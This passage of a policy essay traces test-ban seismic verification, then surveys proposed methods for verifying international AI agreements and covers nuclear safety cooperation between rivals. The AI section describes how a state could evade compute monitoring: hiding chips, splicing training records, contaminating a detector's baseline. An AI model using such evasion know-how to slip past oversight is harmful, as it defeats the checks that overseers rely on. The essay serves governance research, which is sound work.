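where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. By this formula, a magnitude of 4.75 means 19 kilotons. Later measurements put it at about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, where the older, more stable rock carries seismic waves better. The network would therefore have detected much smaller Soviet tests than the Americans feared.

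Governments never built the 1958 network. In March 1962, American and British experts thought it could not be ready much before 1965, according to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1962). By early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were still arguing about inspections on Soviet territory. The Americans wanted eight to ten a year, and the Soviets offered two or three. That summer they agreed to ban tests everywhere except underground. Over the next three decades, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. Richards and Zavales estimate that the 1958 network would have performed about ten times better than what the United States was asking for in 1963.

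### Why small explosions look like earthquakes

An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, and the ground first moves up at some stations and down at others. The 1958 experts relied on this difference. But the ground always trembles slightly, which hides the first movement from a small event. Analysts also have to work out which faint signals came from the same event, because about ten earthquakes a day are as strong as the Rainier test.

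Seismologists developed a better method of telling explosions from earthquakes in the 1960s, too late for the 1963 treaty. It compares waves that travel along the Earth's surface with waves that travel through its interior. In data from Nevada, earthquakes produced surface waves that were, on average, more than six times stronger than those from explosions with equally strong interior waves. By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. The country had spent about $450 million on seismic research by 1970.

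### The Group of Scientific Experts

Diplomats in Geneva occasionally invited seismologists to meetings. After one in July 1973, the Swedish researchers Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson concluded that such meetings would never produce a working monitoring system and that experts needed a permanent group with a political mandate. Sweden proposed one, and the Geneva disarmament conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976.

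The Group of Scientific Experts (GSE) was to specify the stations, communication links and data-processing centres for an international monitoring system. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) lists Romania as the only member of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, at the first session in August 1976. The Soviet Union and five more of its allies had joined by the fourth session a year later, alongside the United States, Britain, Japan, India and Pakistan.

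The group had no power to negotiate, and joining it did not commit a government to a ban. For political reasons, it could study only seismology. In *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?*, Dahlman (2013) credits its success partly to its official status, which persuaded governments to pay for stations and experiments, and partly to continuity, as it met for four weeks a year and had only two chairmen in 20 years. Dahlman was one of the two chairmen, and most histories of the group are by former members, who have reason to rate it highly.

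By March 1978 the group had a basic design. More than 50 stations would use the world's weather-reporting network to send short measurements of every signal to international centres, which would use them to locate events. If an event looked interesting, a centre could ask for the full recordings. The treaty's monitoring system still follows this outline.

### What failed in the tests

The group ran many small trials and three large ones, mostly using natural earthquakes. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, describes the three large trials from the perspective of NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute that took part throughout.

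| Test | Size | Main problems | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 1984 | 75 stations, 37 countries, 3 data centres | Equipment and procedures were not standard enough; centres received only brief measurements | Stations also sent full recordings |
| April to June 1991 | 60 stations, 34 countries, 4 data centres | Late data, disagreement between centres, poor coverage outside Europe | One data centre, a network in two tiers and new software |
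| January 1995 to early 2000 | 133 stations, 60 countries, 1 data centre | Fewer stations than planned; heavy reliance on American money | An international organisation in Vienna took over |

The change after 1984 depended on politics as well as technology. Soviet delegates had long wanted to move slowly. In July 1986, the year after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, the Soviet ambassador proposed exchanging full digital recordings. Soviet experts also began attending technical workshops outside Geneva, and some visited NORSAR in 1987.

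The 1991 test was the most instructive failure. The group reported to the Conference on Disarmament (1991) that about 20 per cent of the 65,000 signal measurements had arrived late and that analysts could not match more than half of the 65,000 to any event. The four centres were supposed to reach the same results, but only about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins had been reported by all four. Those bulletins usually came out a day or two behind a seven-day schedule, and a few were at least 15 days late. About half the stations were in or near Europe, where they recorded many quarry blasts, while Africa and South America had very few stations.

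NORSAR estimated that the 1991 network could detect 90 per cent of events worldwide only at magnitude 4.7 or above. In 1960 the United States had proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, because it thought it could not police smaller ones. The comparison is a little unfair to the group, which had to use whatever stations governments volunteered. But after 15 years the group had also "not yet" addressed how to tell explosions from earthquakes, which it described in its report as crucial for states checking compliance.

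The group responded by replacing the four centres with one, near Washington. About 50 primary stations would send data continuously, and about 100 auxiliary stations would send theirs on request. NORSAR had already developed a better way to match signals to events. Older software started with an estimate of where an event had happened and then searched for signals that fitted. The new method laid a grid of points over the Earth and continuously checked whether signals were reaching the stations at the times expected for an event at each point.

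The 1995 test came closest to a real monitoring service, with daily bulletins and a centre that employed about 50 people. By March 2000 the test had 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations, compared with 58 and 93 in its 1994 plan. The United States paid the centre's costs of roughly $30 million a year.

### What the treaty took over

Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in January 1994, and the United Nations adopted the text on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. Experts from the group presented their plan for the third test to the negotiators in March 1994. The negotiators drew most of their list of 50 primary seismic stations from those taking part in the test, and adopted the group's proposal for 120 auxiliary stations with slight changes. The United States later gave the data centre's software to the new organisation in Vienna, and many of the group's members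 went to work there or joined its technical committee.

Seismic stations make up 170 of the system's 321 stations. The other 151 detect radioactive particles and gases, sound waves in the ocean, and very low-pitched sound in the air. The group had not worked on any of these methods, and countries had shared little knowledge about them, so the negotiators' experts first had to agree on what each method could do. They still finished in the same two years and eight months. A technology could therefore get into the treaty without twenty years of joint research, although the seismic design gave the other networks a model.

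The lack of preparation affected the quality and choice of monitoring methods. Dahlman writes that detection of low-pitched sound and radioactive gases was at an early stage when governments agreed to rely on it. The negotiators left out satellites because of their cost, and sensors for flashes of light and electromagnetic pulses because too few countries had experience with them.

### North Korea's tests

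The treaty is still not in force. It must first be ratified by 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors when the negotiations ended. Eight of them had not ratified it by 2021, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The monitoring system runs anyway, under a preparatory commission that reports having 187 member states (CTBTO, 2025).

North Korea, which has not signed the treaty, carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The network detected all of them, and the data centre quickly sent its analysis to member states. The 2006 explosion was probably smaller than one kiloton, well below the five kilotons that the 1958 experts had hoped to identify. But North Korea announced each test, so the detections are better evidence of the network's sensitivity than of its ability to catch a government trying to hide a test.

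In a less reassuring case from 1979, Soviet engineers set off a nuclear device of a third of a kiloton beside a coal mine in Ukraine, hoping to clear the mine of methane. NORSAR's equipment, 2,200 kilometres away, detected the explosion automatically, but an analyst thought the signal was too poor to include in the final bulletin. The outside world learned of it from a Russian newspaper in 1992. Ringdal and colleagues are confident that today's network would flag such an event as suspicious.

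Even then, the Vienna organisation would not accuse anyone. Governments insisted on judging suspicious events themselves, which is hard for countries without their own seismologists. No government can request an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force.

The system has been useful outside its original purpose, supplying data on the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake and tsunami and on the radioactivity released at Fukushima in 2011. But Dahlman warns that a system defined by a treaty risks becoming obsolete while the science around it improves. Universities and research institutes have built many seismic stations as good as the treaty's own.

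### Did the research hasten the treaty?

Politics seems to have determined the treaty's timing. By the late 1960s, monitoring was good enough to meet the American demands of 1963, and the group had its basic design in 1978, but negotiations did not begin until 1994. By then the Cold War was over, and the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had all stopped testing. The hardest-fought article dealt with the political question of which states had to ratify the treaty before it took effect.

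The research probably shortened the negotiations. The seismic network was already producing daily bulletins 20 months before the UN vote, so negotiators could look at results from a working system when they argued about what it would detect. The same conference took 12 years, from 1980 to 1992, to negotiate the treaty banning chemical weapons. This is weaker evidence because most of those years fell in the Cold War, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of preparation.

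Saving even two or three years may have mattered. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and the US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999. If the negotiators had still been designing a seismic network in 1998, they might have missed their chance to reach an agreement. This cannot be proved, but it suggests that early research can help governments finish before a political opportunity passes, even though it cannot create the opportunity.

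VERTIC (2019), a London organisation that studies verification, consulted governments in four regions about a similar group for nuclear disarmament. But seismology had advantages that other fields may lack. The group could practise on earthquakes every day, the stations were also useful for ordinary science, and a sensor in Norway could detect a test in Kazakhstan without Soviet permission. Researchers who want to verify AI agreements may need access to a rival's data centres before they can practise.

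### Studies as a reason to delay

Critics of the early talks suspected that governments asked for studies to avoid deciding. Khrushchev at first refused to send experts to Geneva in 1958, arguing that a test ban was a political matter. When the Americans presented Latter's theory about muffling explosions in cavities, the Soviets asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it.

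Some evidence supports the critics. At the meeting where American officials discussed the Hardtack II data, one of them argued that the United States would look much better if the talks collapsed over controls than over the link to wider disarmament, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. Soviet negotiators also used technicalities, refusing to consider the new data because the Americans had not used the type of seismometer specified in 1958. In 1982 the Reagan administration declined to resume talks on a ban, citing doubts about verification, although American experts kept working in the Geneva group.

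The scientific doubts had some basis. The experts of 1958 had relied on a single explosion, and a panel that reviewed the problem in 1959 warned that even the new estimates came from a small sample, according to the US State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*. Opponents also had concerns that better seismometers could not have resolved. Pierce Corden, an arms control specialist, points out that American senators had to consider whether the country's weapons would stay reliable without tests.

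Research could also remove an excuse for distrust. For years some Americans accused the Soviet Union of breaking a 1974 agreement that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, because seismic waves from its Kazakhstan site seemed too strong for explosions within that limit. In 1988 the two governments each let the other measure an explosion at its test site. The explosions had similar yields, but one Norwegian station recorded the Soviet one as almost two magnitude units higher. NORSAR had found that a different type of wave gave a more reliable estimate. By that measure the Soviet explosion was within the limit, and the dispute over yields died down.

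Richards and Zavales think problems arise when governments ask scientists whether a monitoring system is good enough. Seismologists can estimate how often a network will miss a five-kiloton explosion, but politicians have to decide how many misses they can accept. Governments that fund research on verifying AI agreements could set that standard before they see the results. Otherwise, opponents of an agreement can demand a more sensitive system each time researchers deliver the one they asked for.

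## Research on verifying AI agreements before any exist

No treaty yet limits how states train or run AI models, but since 2020 researchers have been working out how to verify compliance with one. Like the seismologists of the 1970s, they are working ahead of the diplomats, though they can learn much less from a distance. Outsiders can see a data centre's building and power lines, but not whether its chips are training a medical model or one that writes cyberweapons.

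### What inspectors would need to know

Suppose two rivals agree that neither will widely release a large new model until it has passed certain safety tests. Each declares its data centres and what it uses them for. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the checking into four tasks. Inspectors have to establish that:

- the declared work happened as described, so that a model really came from the data and code its developer named;
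- the declared work obeyed the rules, so that the model really passed its tests;
- the known data centres did no other large-scale work;
- nobody has a large hidden data centre.

A cheat has to defeat only one of these checks, so the whole system is about as strong as its weakest part.

The first two tasks would be easy if inspectors could read a model's weights, training data and code. But these are an AI company's most valuable secrets, and a copied model works as well as the original. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a neutral data centre that both sides would build and guard. A developer would first hand over a short string of characters calculated from its files. The string would reveal nothing about the files, but it would no longer match if anyone changed them. The developer would later load the files into the centre, where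 inspectors would run their tests, and only the results would leave. The paper lists a realistic plan for such a centre among the things researchers still need to produce.

### Counting the chips

Training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. States could require owners to register every chip and its location. Inspectors would visit data centres, compare the serial numbers of a random sample with the register, and install cameras to check that the chips stay there. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart think a register could be running in less than a year. The register would show where the chips are but not what they compute. An enemy could use it to choose targets, although Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where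 their nuclear weapon bases were.

The obvious way to cheat is to keep chips off the register. That is difficult with new chips, because fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones, but companies have already sold millions that nobody tracks centrally. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a search of public sources by the research group Epoch AI, which located facilities housing 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch looked only for large sites, so governments could find more. Epoch also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

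Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips will be the first check to fail as dangerous models come to need less computing power.

### Power meters and network taps

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can measure what goes in and out of them. A chip draws current in a different rhythm when it is training a model than when it is answering users' questions. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He built a detector using only examples of permitted work. On a test day he hid 188 bursts of training among the permitted work, most between five seconds and four minutes long. The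 detector caught all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

Detectors that learn from examples of prohibited training can do worse against disguises they have not seen. Kimpson cites a 2026 study by Rahman and Tajdari in which detection fell to 43 per cent for one such disguise. But his own method depends on an honest recording of permitted work. When he slipped 90 seconds of training into the half-hour of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the detector missed one disguised training run completely and gave no sign of a fault. Inspectors can catch some such failures by running known training and checking that the alarm sounds, but that test would not have exposed this one. Kimpson also used only one chip and a very small model, and did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise to beat the detector.

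A probe that measures electrical current reveals little about a company's secrets, but it cannot show which model the company is training. Inspectors could add up the activity in a data centre and check whether the declared work accounts for it. The total is imprecise because different jobs use anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of a chip's capacity. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a 5 per cent margin of error could hide the work of 5,000, and Baker and colleagues count thousands of chips running for months as large-scale use.

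Network taps show more, because they copy a random sample of the data moving between chips or servers, which inspectors can compare with the declared work. The sample may contain pieces of the model, so both sides have to trust the tap and the computer that analyses its recordings. The tap could not read encrypted data unless the operator shared the key. There is also enough data to fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds or faster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler arrangement, with one device on the connection between a group of chips and the outside world. It would be easier to install but would not record what the chips send one another.

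Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data that outside connection can carry, as well as monitoring it. A narrow link could carry a model's text answers but not the much larger flow of data needed to train one model across several sites. The limit would reveal almost nothing to inspectors, and Scher and Thiergart think it would need only minor changes to existing equipment.

### Checks built into chips

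Many AI chips already have security features that verification could use. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could record its work and sign certificates stating which code and data produced a model. Confidential computing lets two parties run a test on encrypted files without seeing each other's secrets. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it in safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit.

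If these features worked perfectly, inspectors would learn whether a developer had kept the rules and little else. But a party suspected of cheating has the chips in its own building and can take them apart. It may also control the company that designed them. Baker and colleagues note that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke the protections of a certified Intel security module. Hardware flaws usually can't be fixed after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world now has about five times that many frontier chips.

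A cheaper approach, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, puts a separate security processor next to the AI chip, inside a case that detects tampering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends building on existing open-source designs and fitting them to current chips and servers where possible. Some versions could block prohibited work. That would make the agreement easier to enforce, but whoever controlled the permissions could also shut down another country's AI. Baker and colleagues therefore discuss requiring several parties to approve any such action.

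### Re-running a random sample

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. To test a declaration, inspectors pick a checkpoint at random, load it onto trusted machines, and run the declared code on the declared data. If the declaration is true, the result should approximately match the next checkpoint, with small differences because different chips round numbers slightly differently.

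Suppose a developer declares a training run with 10,000 segments between checkpoints, but used prohibited data on pathogens in some of them. If a fraction f of the segments is false and inspectors re-run n, they have a chance of about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

of picking at least one false segment. For now, assume that re-running a false segment always exposes it.

| Segments re-run | Share of the original computing | Chance of detection if 5% are false | If 1% are false | If one segment is false |
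|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 40% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 92% | 39% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 1% | 99% | 63% | 1% |
| 300 | 3% | over 99.9% | 95% | 3% |

A small sample is therefore very likely to catch widespread falsification, and the number of segments needed depends mainly on the fraction that are false, not on the length of the run. Sampling still works well when the test is imperfect. If re-running exposes a false segment only half the time, 100 re-runs still have a 92 per cent chance of catching the developer who falsified 5 per cent. False alarms are harder to handle. If 1 per cent of honest segments fail to match, a sample of 100 will produce one false accusation on average, so the two governments would need to agree beforehand on how to respond.

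A developer could evade checks on training records by joining records from two different runs and presenting them as one. Only the segment at the join would be false, and random sampling would almost certainly miss it. Baker and colleagues recommend testing every segment with methods that need little computation, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. A developer might also write code that copies a prepared answer from the data instead of calculating one. Researchers have partial defences, such as randomly choosing the order of the training data, but have tested them only in small experiments.

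Re-running also cannot detect undeclared work. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips save, at random moments about once every ten days, a fingerprint of the weights in their memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask the owner which declared training run each fingerprint came from. A fingerprint that matched none of them would reveal a secret run.

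One estimate assumes ten million chips worldwide and a training run of 10²⁵ calculations, which about 300 H100s could finish in a year. A 90 per cent chance of detecting the run within 30 days of its end would require about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. With today's 20.2 million chips, roughly twice as many inspectors would be needed. A run ten times larger would require about a tenth as many inspections, because it would leave records on more chips. But the method depends on chips that can keep these records reliably, and many older ones cannot.

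### Asking the staff

Large AI projects employ many people who could reveal a violation. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on its GPT-4 model, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. Inspectors could interview employees privately, and governments could reward and protect those who report cheating. These methods apply to all four tasks and can also uncover a plan to tamper with chips or sensors. To protect trade secrets, the two sides could restrict interviews to an agreed list of questions.

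Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but doubt anyone can say how well they would work. A government could confine a secret project to a few loyal people and watch them closely. Whistleblowing will also become less effective as AI systems take over more of the engineering, because projects will have fewer human employees who could report violations.

### Lead times, money and prototypes

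| Method | Published lead time | Main cost or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews and whistleblowing | Little preparation (Baker and colleagues) | Staff may be loyal or afraid |
| Chip registry | Under 1 year (Scher and Thiergart) | Finding chips already sold |
| Sensors and other devices outside the chip | Perhaps several months (Harack and colleagues) | Possibly one device per chip |
| Security processor added to existing chips | 1–3 years (Scher and Thiergart) | Getting access to the chips; making cases tamper-proof |
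| New, more secure chips | 2–5 years (Scher and Thiergart) | $120 billion to replace four million (Baker and colleagues) |

These figures are experts' guesses about things nobody has built at scale. The "several months" is for designing, building and installing simple devices with a focused effort. Scher and Thiergart think producing enough monitoring equipment could take months to years. For the whole problem of regulating work in data centres, Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify an agreement today but could after five years of serious effort. The neutral data centre may be among the slowest parts, because both sides must be sure that no supplier has hidden a flaw in its chips. The case for starting on it early is therefore one of the strongest.

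Funding for this research has been scarce. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees in 2024, and funders announced a further $2–10 million for work on hardware mechanisms in 2025. Together, these sums are well below what the United States once spent each year on the test-ban data centre. Staffing may also be expensive. Uppsala University (2026) compares the $80,000–130,000 a year that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn with the $500,000–3 million that leading AI companies may pay senior engineers.

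Practical work picked up in 2026. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running computations on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat Lucid's equipment, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This outside team is especially valuable because both companies stand to gain if governments buy such equipment.

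These are still small trials, and nearly all the work is Western. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that a workshop of about 40 people in Berkeley, California, found essentially no community in China working on verification for AI treaties. Chinese officials would be unlikely to trust a sensor that only Americans had designed and tested. IFP, an American think tank, wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to help lead a consortium with industry to build and deploy prototypes. It also recommends using the US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures.

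### Will the equipment fit later systems?

Uppsala University notes that the inspection procedures of the 1997 chemical weapons treaty still largely work because the weapons have changed little, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years, and satellites may begin to miss data centres close to that size. New secure chips could arrive after the threat they were designed for has moved to smaller sites.

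The dangerous activity may also change. Much current research focuses on detecting training, but people can also do harm by running an existing model, which can take far fewer chips. Limits on computing also don't stop researchers from inventing more efficient methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how states might check compliance with limits on the research itself, but that work is at an early stage.

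Designers have tried to allow for such changes. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes checks that governments could update after installation, and Harack and colleagues assumed that developers would be able to spread training across many small data centres. Baker and colleagues accept that no system can hold back a given capability forever. They propose monitoring the largest projects, which will probably still need many chips, and preparing defences before others catch up.

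I think this answers the objection for agreements about the most advanced models, but not for a permanent ban on a particular capability. New software can change what a security processor checks for, but it cannot locate an unregistered chip. Interviews and neutral testing facilities depend less on the current generation of chips, so money spent on them is less likely to be wasted.

### Does the research make a treaty look closer than it is?

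Headlines about a detector that caught every hidden training run could persuade officials that only the negotiations remain. Governments could then delay domestic safety rules while they wait for a treaty, or sign one that they cannot yet police. Even Harack and colleagues, who are optimistic about verification, expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited after five years of work, and say that most AI computing will stay unverifiable without political will. Participants in the Berkeley workshop disagreed about whether even finished, well-tested equipment would change leaders' decisions.

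Supporters reply that the tools are useful without a treaty. A regulator could use them to check a company's safety claims, and a customer could confirm which model a cloud provider was running. An article in Lawfare argues that companies need evidence of one another's compliance before they can trust industry-wide safety rules. Baker and colleagues add that the United States might sell chips to more countries if it could see how buyers used them. These uses would give engineers practice and income. They are also easier than verifying a treaty, because a company that lies to its regulator seldom has a government's intelligence agencies and chip factories to help it. Success with companies would therefore not show that the same equipment could catch a state.

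## Nuclear safety technology shared between rivals

To verify an AI agreement, engineers from rival states would probably have to work together for years on equipment that both sides trust. Nuclear weapons scientists have tried something similar. In the 1960s American officials told the Soviet Union how to stop its weapons from being used without orders, and later American laboratories worked with Russian and Chinese ones on guarding and handling nuclear material. Supporters hope such work also builds trust that will hold in a crisis, while critics worry about what a rival learns from it.

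### Coded locks

A permissive action link is a lock in or on a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming or launching the weapon without the right code. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe. The earliest were little more than locks on the control and firing systems. Later ones encrypt some of the settings a weapon needs to detonate properly, and may wreck the weapon if someone tries to bypass them.

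The United States had a selfish reason to want locks on Soviet weapons, since a rogue Soviet officer might have fired one at an American city. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon official John McNaughton described the locks in a public speech, apparently hoping that Moscow would copy them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) mentions that the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in those years. The designs seem to have shown the principle of the lock but not the details of a working model.

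In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site, Lop Nur. Hecker (2026) recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that Agnew's hosts asked for help with permissive action links. The US Department of Energy refused because it thought the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade such help. Agnew found the refusal short-sighted. The legal argument also looks weak, because the treaty's ban on assistance concerns states without nuclear weapons, and China had first tested one in 1964.

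### Principles and designs

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares American dealings with the Soviet Union, Russia and China in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), he emphasises two factors, the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides. A government can share a simple safety technology by stating a general principle. A complex one has to fit a particular weapon, so experts from both sides must work through the details together. This collaboration may reveal how the helper's weapons work and where the recipient's are weak. The recipient may also fear that a lock supplied by its rival contains a hidden switch for disabling the weapon.

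Los Alamos scientists concluded in 1994 that Chinese warheads probably lacked "one-point safety". A warhead is one-point safe if accidentally setting off its conventional explosive at any single point cannot cause a significant nuclear explosion. Stating that goal reveals no secrets, but helping Chinese designers reach it would have required discussing a warhead's internal design.

| Technology | What the two sides had to discuss | What happened |
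|---|---|---|
| The idea of a coded lock | A general principle | The United States shared it with the Soviet Union in the 1960s |
| Working coded locks | How the lock connects to the weapon | The United States refused China's request |
| Fences, measuring instruments and accounts for nuclear material | Little about weapons | American laboratories shared them with Russia and China |
| Accident-resistant containers for plutonium cores | The cores' size and heat | American and Russian engineers worked on them from 1992 |
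| Safe dismantlement of warheads | How a warhead comes apart | Russia raised it in 1992; the first formal workshop took place in 2000 |

The table fits Ding's account, although five cases chosen after the fact are a weak test of it. It also shows that principle and design are hard to separate, since even building a box requires knowing something about what goes inside.

Technical experts can sometimes reduce how much they have to reveal to a rival. When Soviet and American scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites in 1988, the Soviets worried that the measuring cables would pick up signals containing secrets about the bomb. At first they found it hard to explain the problem without disclosing those secrets. Then they realised that measuring the explosion's yield didn't require the high-frequency part of the signal, so they could filter it out. Evgeny Avrorin of the Russian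 weapons laboratory at Snezhinsk tells this story in *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Hecker, 2023), which collects participants' memories.

### Russian and American laboratories after 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of nuclear weapons and a great deal of nuclear material were at risk of theft or accident. Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, invited the heads of Russia's two main weapons laboratories to the United States, and the directors visited each other's sites in early 1992. Roth (2016), in *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation*, traces these invitations to relationships that began during the 1988 experiment.

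The laboratories moved faster than their governments. In 1993, while Washington was still considering a Russian proposal on warhead safety, the American laboratory Sandia used $1 million of its own weapons budget to start joint work. By the end of September the Americans had 40 projects under way with Russian colleagues, averaging only about $12,500 each. The Russians greeted one visiting team with a shout of "Colleagues!" Few people anywhere did this kind of work, and Rady Ilkaev, a senior Russian scientist, recalls the meetings as a way out of isolation. The meetings also showed Russian security officials that scientists could talk without breaking the rules.

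These meetings helped the governments reach a formal agreement. Negotiators needed only three rounds in 1994 to finish the text of the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement, which the two governments signed that December. Paul White of Los Alamos attributes the speed to trust among the scientists, though the Russians had also arrived with a draft.

Money mattered too. Yuri Barmakov, who ran a weapons institute in Moscow, admits that curiosity and "materialistic interest" first motivated his side, and that even modest contracts were a great help. Others in Hecker's roundtable insist that money was not the main reason. But one side was paying most of the bills, and Olga Vorontsova, of the laboratory at Sarov, remembers that this inequality constantly threatened the relationship.

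The Americans supplied railway cars, protective equipment and tools for emergency teams. Scientists from both countries looked for weak points in security at Russian nuclear sites and then improved it, eventually at naval and missile bases where the military stored warheads. The Russian navy made the Americans promise to keep that work secret, even from colleagues. At a workshop in 2000, Americans explained how to use a solvent to remove explosives that had stuck to other warhead parts, and a Russian specialist called it "a gift".

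By 2003 the programme was weakening. Its funding was shrinking, as was the range of permitted topics, while officials argued over who would be liable for accidents and Russia insisted on a more formal agreement for some of the work. Roger Hagengruber of Sandia also blames wasteful government management and companies that exploited the programme for profit, which made Russia's security service more suspicious. In 2014, after the conflict in Ukraine began, the United States stopped cooperating on nuclear energy and Russia stopped cooperating on nuclear security. By 2015 politics prevented Hecker and two of his former Russian counterparts from publishing a joint book about their work, so they planned separate editions.

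### China and the espionage charges

Chinese nuclear scientists were visiting American laboratories by 1972. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University with close ties to the weapons programme, toured several of them with a delegation in 1978 and arranged visits in both directions for the next 16 years. In 1994 he advised Hecker to deal either with the Chinese laboratories as a scientist or with the government as an official, with "no mixing".

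That October, Hecker took four colleagues to Mianyang, the centre of China's weapons research. Personal warmth between the two sides got the visitors into the buildings, and their hosts spoke candidly about many subjects, saying they wanted to carry out a few more nuclear tests before a ban. They did not mention that they were carrying out one that week, and Hecker learned of it only later.

Hecker wanted to begin with open scientific research and work up to weapons safety. The US State Department limited the programme to preventing proliferation and safeguarding nuclear material, and officials from six parts of the government supervised it. These controls reduced the risk of leaks, but they also made Los Alamos lose its close ties with the weapons scientists at Mianyang. The programme's main result was a joint demonstration in Beijing in June 1998 of a system for protecting and accounting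 for nuclear material.

By then a congressional committee under Christopher Cox was investigating whether China had obtained American missile technology. It widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories because an informant had shown the CIA in 1995 that China held secret information about American warheads. The committee concluded in 1999 that China had stolen designs for the most advanced American warheads. In March of that year the New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos, and the government dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, but he pleaded guilty to mishandling restricted information. The judge apologised to him, although Hecker considers Lee's security violations egregious.

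China broke off contact with the American laboratories. In 2004 Hu Side, who had hosted Hecker at Mianyang, was willing to resume, but the general in charge wanted an American letter saying that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Officials in Washington could agree on "legal" but not on "beneficial". The scientists still trusted each other enough to plan new projects, but cooperation did not resume because neither government would give way on the wording.

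### What did the rivals learn?

In 1999, a panel of experts under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage from Chinese espionage. It confirmed that China had obtained secret warhead information by spying, and thought this had probably sped up Chinese work, more by guiding China's own designs than by letting it copy American ones. The panel asked for a separate assessment of the risks and benefits of scientific contacts rather than recommending an end to them, and noted that they could help with safety and with preventing proliferation. Hecker, who is not a neutral source because he is a former director of Los Alamos, points out that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage there.

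Capability can leak without spying. Hecker himself believes that Chinese visitors cared less about particular secrets than about how American laboratories train people, run experiments and check computer models. China then rebuilt its weapons complex along similar lines, and he now judges it competitive in most of the technology for maintaining warheads without testing. Classification rules protect documents and designs but do little to stop a visitor from learning how to run a good laboratory. It is impossible to say how much of China's progress came from the laboratory visits, because thousands of Chinese students were learning the same habits at American universities, and most of the rebuilding took place after 1999.

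The Americans also learned from the contacts. Agnew brought home rock samples from Lop Nur, which Los Alamos wanted to help interpret seismic signals from Chinese tests. Three of the five Americans who visited the site in 1990 worked in intelligence. When the contacts ended, the United States lost one of its few sources of information on China's weapons programme.

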